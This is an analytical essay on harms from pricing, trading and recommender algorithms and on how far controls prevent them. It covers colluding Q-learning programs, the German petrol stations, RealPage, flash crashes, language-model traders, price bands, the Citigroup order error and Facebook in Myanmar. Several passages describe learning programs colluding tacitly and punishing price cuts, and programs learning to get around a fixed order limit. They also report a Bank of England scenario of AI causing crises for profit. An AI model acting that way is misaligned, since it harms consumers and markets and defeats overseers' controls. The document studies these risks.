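With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If a period lasts an hour, that is 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start rising much earlier and that firms could train their programs in advance. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so what a program had learned was mostly specific to its old partner. But the new pairs then learned to collude in less than a tenth of the original time.

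A faster learning method also helps programs reach high prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used programs that treat nearby prices as similar, so each experience improves many estimates at once. They could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly pricing. But they had learned punishments that made price cuts unprofitable in only 36 percent of the simulations. In the others, a firm could have gained by cutting its price, but the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent.

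Others doubt that the programs collude at all. A program might keep its price high only because it never learned that a lower one would earn more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute the apparent collusion to such poor exploration. It also cites a later distinction by Calvano's team between "genuine" collusion, which punishments sustain, and "spurious" collusion, which is a failure to learn. In the 2020 experiment, about half of the sessions ended with both programs responding to each other as profitably as they could, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit by responding imperfectly. Together with the punishments, this suggests that much of the collusion was genuine.

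The result depends on the setup. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. This may be compatible with the 2020 experiment, because one program's random prices make it harder for the other to learn, and in that experiment the random prices faded away. The 2024 paper also notes that nobody has shown that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which a program that learned faster exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it, so competitors with different software may find it harder to keep prices high.

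Programs can also raise prices without planning or punishment. Calvano and colleagues mention revenue management systems that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. If two such systems happen to raise prices together, each loses few customers and may underestimate how much customers care about price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites a similar result for firms that first try random prices and then act as if they had no competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can exceed the competitive level without threats, even when the algorithms are reasonable.

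Algorithms can also harm markets without learning. *Learning to Charge More* cites work by Brown and MacKay in which simple pricing rules lead to higher prices. Suppose one of the two petrol stations installs a one-line program that copies the other's price within a minute. If the other station cuts its price to €1.75, it attracts hardly any new customers and its profit falls at once from €200 to €150, so it has no reason to compete on price.

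A person has to choose the copying rule, and an investigator can read it in the code. But the learning programs developed their punishments by themselves, and Calvano and colleagues stress that the programs left no trace of an agreement. This is the best argument that learning adds a harm of its own. Learning may not raise prices more than a well-chosen fixed rule would, but it can raise them without anyone intending it.

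### German petrol stations

The best-known field study covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden, lasting changes in behaviour typical of the software, such as repricing more often. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

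If a station adopted the software because its local market was already changing, a later rise in its margin would be weak evidence that the software caused the rise. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions made at brand headquarters. A national brand's decision to adopt makes its stations more likely to do so, but depends little on conditions in any one local market.

Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. Frick reports no significant change when a station adopted alone and an increase of almost a third when competitors adopted together, which would raise a margin of 9 cents a litre to almost 12.

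The software apparently weakened competition. The pattern is hard to explain as better management, because software that just helped owners find a better price should also have raised earnings for stations without competitors and for lone adopters.

It is less clear that learning was responsible. Margins rose gradually over about two years, as one would expect of programs that learn, but Frick notes that people took a similar time to reach collusion in another study of petrol prices. The researchers could not inspect the software, so they compared stations that used it with stations that did not, rather than comparing programs that learn with programs that follow fixed rules.

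Competing stations may also have used the same software, since Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted theirs from one supplier, a2i Systems. In a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the research team, raise the possibility that a shared supplier could coordinate the firms it supplies. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* cites a model by Cao and Hu in which a shared AI model raises prices because it moves its users' prices together. Similarity between the programs could therefore explain the higher margins in Germany just as well as learning could.

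### RealPage and shared data

The same question arises about rent-setting software, one of Chan and colleagues' examples. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Their complaint alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used the combined data to recommend a rent for each apartment. The department argued that this let landlords align their rents instead of competing for tenants. RealPage denied breaking the law and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

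In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It would also change features that limited price cuts. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish whether the software raised rents. By that November, many of the landlords had also agreed to settle separate suits brought by tenants.

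The alleged harm required little agency from the software. The department could have made much the same complaint if the landlords had sent their private data to a consultant who phoned each of them with a recommended rent. Landlords could also reject the software's recommendations, so it affected rents less directly than a program that sets prices itself. The proposed settlement is consistent with this view, since it would let RealPage keep selling pricing software but restrict its data and some of its rules.

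Restricting data doesn't always lower prices, though. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied petrol retailers that had shared detailed, frequent data on their prices. After a competition case, one firm lost access to the data while the others kept it, and margins rose. They explain that a firm that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't respond to them quickly, which in effect commits it to its own price. Because the experiment changed who had the data but not how much the firms' software could learn, it shows that access to data can change prices on its own. It doesn't predict what would happen if all landlords lost the data together.

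To separate the two explanations for RealPage, researchers would need to compare rents under the same software with and without competitors' private data, and also give that data to landlords who set rents by hand.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where programs could complete millions of trades in days or hours. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Several traders know something about what an asset is worth, and each uses Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If they all trade heavily, the price quickly moves to the asset's true value and little profit remains. They can share a larger profit by all trading less.

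The programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first occurred when others did little random trading. An unusual price then showed that someone had traded too much, and the programs responded by trading heavily for a while, which works like the punishment after a price cut.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices carried much less information about the other programs' trades, but the programs still avoided trading heavily. When a heavy trade lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of how profitable heavy trading was and rarely tried it again, so it never corrected the estimate. All the programs made this mistake, and all profited from it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the first route artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

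The second route is a problem for any simple link between agency and harm, because the traders profit from learning badly in the same way, and a program that explored more thoroughly might compete harder. Both routes harm the people who trade with these programs and anyone who relies on the market price, which reflects less of the traders' information.

### Crashes without learning

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a stock market with two kinds of trader. Slow traders act at regular intervals. They either bet that the price will return to the asset's true value or follow the recent trend, and they tend to switch to whichever approach has been more profitable. High-frequency traders act only when the last price change exceeds a threshold. They buy or sell with equal probability, size their orders to match those already in the order book, and soon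 cancel whatever remains unfilled.

In the simulations, a flash crash was a fall of at least 5 percent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Runs of 1,200 simulated minutes with both kinds of trader averaged 8.8 flash crashes. Runs without the high-frequency traders had none, and price movements were typically a quarter as large. The high-frequency traders reacted to the same price changes, so their sell orders sometimes bunched together. They also widened the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell. Faster order cancellation made crashes more frequent but shorter.

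The high-frequency traders in this model have almost no agency. They follow fixed rules and do not learn, while the slow traders adapt to their own results. The crashes stopped when the high-frequency traders were removed. The harm therefore came from speed and from many programs reacting to the same signal, although the model doesn't separate these two causes. The model also exaggerates the danger, since it produces a flash crash about every two and a quarter hours of trading.

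Real markets have much smaller and shorter crashes. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted cases in which a share price moved more than 0.8 percent in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over more than ten trades. Among 100 heavily traded US stocks, they found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from one stock, American Airlines, which had 444 events on a single day in 2021 during a buying frenzy. Just over half of the events in each year were crashes, and the rest were upward spikes.

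The gap between the best buy and sell offers usually widened before the event began, and the largest jumps happened after relatively little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is a brief shortage of liquidity, which occurs when traders cancel their offers and someone then places an order that trades immediately. They found similar patterns in 2007 and 2008, when people did more of the trading. In their view, it doesn't matter whether a person, a high-frequency trader or some other program cancels the offers.

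That is indirect evidence against blaming agency. The data show prices and trades but not who traded, so the researchers could not compare events started by people with those started by programs. They accept that other mechanisms may play a part and that complete order-book records would allow a better test.

### Traders built on language models

Language models can interpret news and decide what to do about it, so trading agents built on them have more freedom than the programs of 2010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that 400 such agents deepen a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Both figures come from a simulation:

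1. The researchers showed three language models a range of market situations, in each of which the model held 300 shares, and recorded how often it chose to buy, sell or wait.
2. They built an artificial market for one asset worth $100. A scripted program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2 percent. They chose this size to resemble the crash of 2010.
3. They added 400 agents with 300 shares each. Every four minutes, each agent bought, sold or waited with the probabilities recorded for DeepSeek's model. The price now fell 17.3 percent.

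DeepSeek's model tended to sell when the price had dropped sharply and its shares had lost money. After a 6 percent fall, it did so in 89 percent of cases. The agents together owned 120,000 shares, more than half as many as the scripted program sold, so it isn't surprising that their sales deepened the fall.

The table shows how the result changes with the model, the speed and the similarity of the agents. All versions except the first have 400 agents.

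| Version | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek's model, deciding every 4 minutes | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek's model, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek's model, each agent on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek's model, with five different investor personalities | 14.1% |
| A mixture of the three models | 12.8% |
| Google's Gemini model | 10.8% |
| OpenAI's Luna model | 9.2% |

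OpenAI's model didn't change the size of the fall because it never traded on price changes alone. All three models have roughly the same freedom, so that freedom can't explain why one nearly doubled the fall and another left it unchanged. The outcome depended on whether the model sold when prices fell. Speed made the crash much worse, and differences in timing, personality or model made it milder.

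The agents in the simulated market drew their decisions from a table of recorded answers and did no reasoning of their own. The table has only nine answers for each situation, but the fall stayed between about 15.8 and 18.1 percent after allowing for this. In a check where a live model made the decisions, the results matched well. But the check used OpenAI's model after a fake news headline, so it doesn't confirm the figure of 17.3 percent.

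The same paper includes a rough comparison with a fixed rule, in which each agent had a stop-loss order set at a 3 percent loss. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half, because each round of sales pushed other agents past the same limit. The rule did far more damage than the language models' own decisions. However, the stop-loss could act between an agent's decisions, which came once every four minutes, so the two cases also differ in speed. A fairer test would check the stop-loss only once every four minutes.

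## How much of the harm can oversight prevent?

Since the 2010 Flash Crash, US exchanges have had automatic limits that block share trades at the most absurd prices. Similar controls inside Citigroup stopped most of a $444 billion order that a trader entered by mistake in 2022. But such controls can also do harm, as critics say they did on 24 August 2015.

If a control prevents a harm without changing the algorithms, their agency alone was not enough to cause it. If the algorithms act too fast for any control to work, blaming their agency is much the same as blaming weak oversight, because agency partly means acting without approval.

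### The rules that followed the 2010 crash

After the crash, the exchanges first paused trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly. In April 2013 they began replacing these pauses with limit up-limit down, which sets a band around each share's recent average price and allows no trades outside it.

If a share has averaged $40 over the past few minutes and its band is 5 percent, it can trade only between $38 and $42. If a rush of selling uses up every offer to buy above $38, the next trade can't happen at one cent, as some Accenture trades did in 2010. Instead, the price stays at $38 for up to 15 seconds. If buyers don't return by then, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes. The price can then move further if there is a good reason, such as bad news about the company.

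A price band works the same way whether the seller is a person, a program that follows a fixed rule, or a program that learns. If it prevents a crash, it does so without changing any seller's agency.

The SEC made the system permanent in 2019. Its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites a finding by SEC economists that the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings more than the earlier pauses had. Exchanges also had to cancel fewer trades. In over 90 percent of cases, a share that hit its limit resumed normal trading within five seconds, which suggests that most of these episodes were momentary shortages of buyers or sellers. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades among less heavily traded securities. The SEC thought the cause might be a flaw in how exchanges set the first reference price of the day, which has since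 been corrected. All of this evidence compares different periods, so other changes in the market could explain some of the improvement.

Narrowing the band blocks more mistaken trades but can also stop a price from reaching the level that buyers and sellers would agree on. Until the 2019 order, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day. Historical data suggested that ending this could quadruple the number of times shares hit their limits in that period. The exchanges expected a smaller increase because traders would learn to keep their offers inside the narrower band. The SEC accepted the change but asked the exchanges to check afterwards whether traders had done so.

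Price bands protect the market from a bad order that has already arrived, while the market access rule, in force since 2011, is meant to stop the order before it leaves the firm. Brokers must have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight still lost $460 million in 2012, so requiring controls did not ensure that the firm had them. According to WilmerHale, Knight's annual certificate, which the chief executive must sign, stated that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC objected that this did not certify that the controls complied.

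A third rule, Regulation SCI, requires exchanges and certain other important market operators to have policies for designing, testing, maintaining and monitoring their critical systems. The SEC proposed it in March 2013, seven months before it penalised Knight, and adopted it in 2014. As proposed, it covered only brokers that ran trading venues above a certain size, so it did little about the programs most brokers use.

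### When the pauses got in the way

On Monday 24 August 2015, amid a worldwide sell-off over fears about China's economy, US shares fell sharply as the market opened. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the study's summary.

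As in 2010, there was heavy selling and very few buyers. The number of shares on offer near the best prices was more than 70 percent lower than usual for the largest companies, and more than 90 percent lower for exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading pauses in 327 of these products.

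A band based on recent prices can block a recovery as well as a fall. Suppose a fund worth $100 drops to $70 in a panic and its band is then 5 percent. Its upper limit is $73.50. If trading pauses there, reopens at $73.50 and does the same at each new limit, the fund goes through seven five-minute pauses, or 35 minutes, before it gets back to $100.

The Security Traders Association's *LULD Amendment 18 ETF Comment Letter* (2019) argues that something like this happened. Citing the SEC's research, it reports that 66 percent of the pauses that day interrupted rising prices, and that 88 percent came as prices recovered and the bands narrowed at 9:45.

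The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examines 462 funds. Trading paused in only 90 of them, but it paused more than four times in 50 of those and 11 times in one. The analysis also compares three funds that follow the S&P 500. Trading in one of them, IVV, paused twice, and between the two pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times the average. For the other two funds, the gap was about six times its usual size.

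The three funds held essentially the same shares, so news about those shares can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the pauses drove market makers away from IVV or the market makers left first, which would have made the fund more likely to hit a limit and be paused.

US exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous close, but this safeguard was not triggered. SPY fell by more than 7 percent, while the published index fell only 5.2 percent. The index uses prices from each company's main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index used Friday's closing prices. For example, if half of an index by value has fallen 8 percent and the other half still shows Friday's prices, the published fall is only 4 percent.

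The index was a poor proxy for the market just when the exchanges needed an accurate one. A halt may not have helped, though, since SPY recovered much of its loss within minutes.

The Trade reported that the SEC's study blamed trading rules and opening procedures for worsening the volatility. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) describes the same study as purely factual, with little conjecture and no policy recommendations. The claim that the pauses did harm therefore depends more on the industry's reading of the data than on a finding by the regulator, and people in the industry had their own interests. For example, the asset manager BlackRock sells many of the funds that trade this way, and its paper *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) called the day the first true test of the reforms.

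However, the exchanges did change the pauses, while leaving the trading programs alone. Since November 2017, a paused share has resumed trading only after an auction on its main exchange, and the range of prices allowed in the auction widens gradually if buyers and sellers can't agree. In the example above, the fund could return to $100 much faster. The exchanges told the SEC that prices after pauses had since been stable, including in the volatile markets of February 2018, although nothing like 24 August had happened again.

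The exchanges now want to extend the price bands to trading at night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. Under the plan in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a share that closed at $50 and last traded at $55 in the evening could trade between $40 (20 percent below the lower price) and $66 (20 percent above the higher one). The exchanges concede that the bands may sometimes keep a price from reflecting new information.

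### What stopped Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader missed the mistake despite several checks and warnings. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the full value of the order. But a price feed was down and the software had replaced the missing price with −1, so the figure was −58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those that traders could override. A second window gave the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

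The table follows the order through the firm's systems. Its figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two UK regulators that fined Citigroup.

| What happened | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the mistaken order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits on the size of each share order stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
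| The trading system rejected orders because data were missing or markets were closed | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the order by value, but the rest was still more than 400 times the amount the trader had meant to sell.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after trading began. It sold so little partly because the order went to an execution algorithm designed to spread the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

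The most important missing control was a fixed limit on the total value of an order. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. It stood at $4 billion at the time of the error, and the London desk adopted the same limit 11 days later. Another control, which suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far, stopped only eight of the orders. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

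Human monitoring did not stop any of the order. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. When prices fell, that desk phoned colleagues and searched the news for an explanation, without realising that its own firm was selling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded a related trade correctly.

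The Citigroup penalty notices are better evidence than usual that controls matter, because some controls stopped measurable parts of the order and another Citigroup desk already had the control that was missing. Regulators' penalty notices do naturally concentrate on controls, as the SEC's order against Knight did, and Citigroup settled both cases in return for a 30 percent discount on its fines.

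Agency played almost no part, since a person made the mistake and a program sold the shares on a schedule. The program also wasn't too fast for people to oversee, since staff had several minutes to react and the trader eventually did.

### Should we expect accidents anyway?

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is a reason to doubt that more controls will be enough. Perrow published it in 1984, after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and Gipiškis and colleagues apply it to both trading and recommenders.

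According to Perrow, accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling, which Min and Borch see in automated markets, leaves people little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to clear up a misunderstanding between departments. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can anticipate most of the ways it might fail. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw.

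Safety devices don't necessarily prevent harm, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management, because operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, while operators of a tightly coupled system need to follow strict rules immediately.

The theory fits 24 August 2015 well. Price bands, late openings and an index based on each company's main exchange were each sensible, but in combination they halted trading in funds whose prices were recovering and left the market-wide safeguard unused.

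Like a normal accident, Citigroup's error had a combination of causes that would have been hard to predict. It happened on a British bank holiday, when one price feed was down, the tool that traders could have used to build the order was unavailable, one team was on leave and a limit was still set for the pandemic. But a limit on total value would have stopped the order, whatever its causes. Perrow's pessimism is less justified when engineers can describe the dangerous outcome with a single number.

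Min and Borch are more hopeful, because they think trading firms can learn to catch small errors before they grow. An earlier mistake at Citigroup shows why this could help and why it is hard. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), an exchange rejected both halves of a matching purchase and sale in May 2018, but staff noticed only one of the alerts in time. So they bought 2 million shares without making the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

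Looking for small errors helps only if the firm acts on what it finds before the next one. Citigroup improved its systems after the earlier error, and its auditors later found other weaknesses. The regulator also repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. Yet four years later, staff again failed to act on alerts during a much larger error. The firm had tested its systems one at a time but had not followed an order through all of them, which might have exposed the gap.

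Better habits inside a firm would also have done little to prevent the trouble on 24 August 2015, because it came from rules that many exchanges shared and that only the exchanges and the SEC could change.

### Will the same controls work on autonomous traders?

The Bank of England has become more worried about this question over the past two years. In April 2025 its financial policy committee warned that increasingly autonomous programs might manipulate markets for profit. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) describes the committee's scenario, in which programs could even create crises intentionally. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* explains that a program might learn that large price movements are profitable and then act to cause them. The committee was also concerned that programs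 from different firms might converge on similar strategies. It did not claim that any program had done these things.

A year later, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) adds that the tests would focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

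The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden went further in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, warning that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a person approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is considering whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. It is also exploring whether designers could build public policy goals into an agent's objective. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a possible change of position, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing framework was sufficient.

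The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from many countries, opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 about sound practices for adopting AI. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, later warned G20 finance ministers about AI. But according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026), he was concerned about cyber attacks and a possible fall in the value of AI investments, which are different problems from autonomous trading.

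Breeden is probably right that people can't approve every trade, but they couldn't in 2010 either. The exchange's five-second pause that year and Citigroup's limits in 2022 worked without anyone's approval because they were automatic, like the trading itself. Fast trading is much harder to control with a person reading alerts than with a fixed limit that orders must pass before they execute.

A fixed limit is less effective against a program that adapts to it. Suppose a rule suspends any order over $25 million, and a program learns that ten orders of $20 million each go through. The limit no longer restricts how much the program can sell, even though nobody told it to get around the rule. The oversight fails because the program is free to find its own methods, so agency and inadequate oversight together explain the harm. The 2010 selling program also avoided a limit on the size of single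 orders, but only because its designers had made it split orders up. A limit on total sales would be harder to evade in either case.

The choice of safeguard also matters in simulations. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a fake headline made language-model traders sell. The pause that US exchanges use never started, whereas automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the models prevented the crash.

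### Oversight of a feed: Facebook in Myanmar

Recommenders are harder to control in this way, because no measure as simple as the value of an order separates a harmful feed from a harmless one. The best-known failure happened in Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into neighbouring Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years on Facebook, which for many people in Myanmar was practically the whole internet.

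A United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not determine how far posts had led to violence, but it called for an independent investigation. A review that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. The company had employed very few moderators who could read Burmese.

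In 2022 Amnesty International accused Facebook of contributing to the harm done to the Rohingya, as well as failing to remove hateful posts about them. It argued that Facebook's ranking had promoted those posts because they drew engagement.

The evidence that moderation in Myanmar was inadequate is stronger than the evidence that engagement ranking spread hatred, since the company accepted that its moderation was inadequate. Nobody ran an experiment there that gave some users a feed without engagement ranking, so it is hard to say how much less hatred they would have seen. Army officers and others also spread hatred deliberately, and they would have had an audience under any ranking.

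The two explanations are also compatible. If 1,000 hateful posts would each reach 100 people without ranking, and moderators remove 80 percent of them before anyone sees them, the other 200 get 20,000 views. If ranking increases each post's audience to 1,000 people, those 200 posts get 200,000 views, and moderators would have to remove 98 percent of the original posts to get back to 20,000. A ranker that promotes harmful posts therefore makes the same level of oversight less effective.

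Oversight can still reduce the spread of harmful content. Facebook's emergency measures during the 2020 election seem to have reduced misinformation while its learning system stayed on. But staff knew when the election would be and roughly what to look for. A slow change in what millions of people read or believe has no date to prepare for, and no single moment when someone watching the system would know to stop it.
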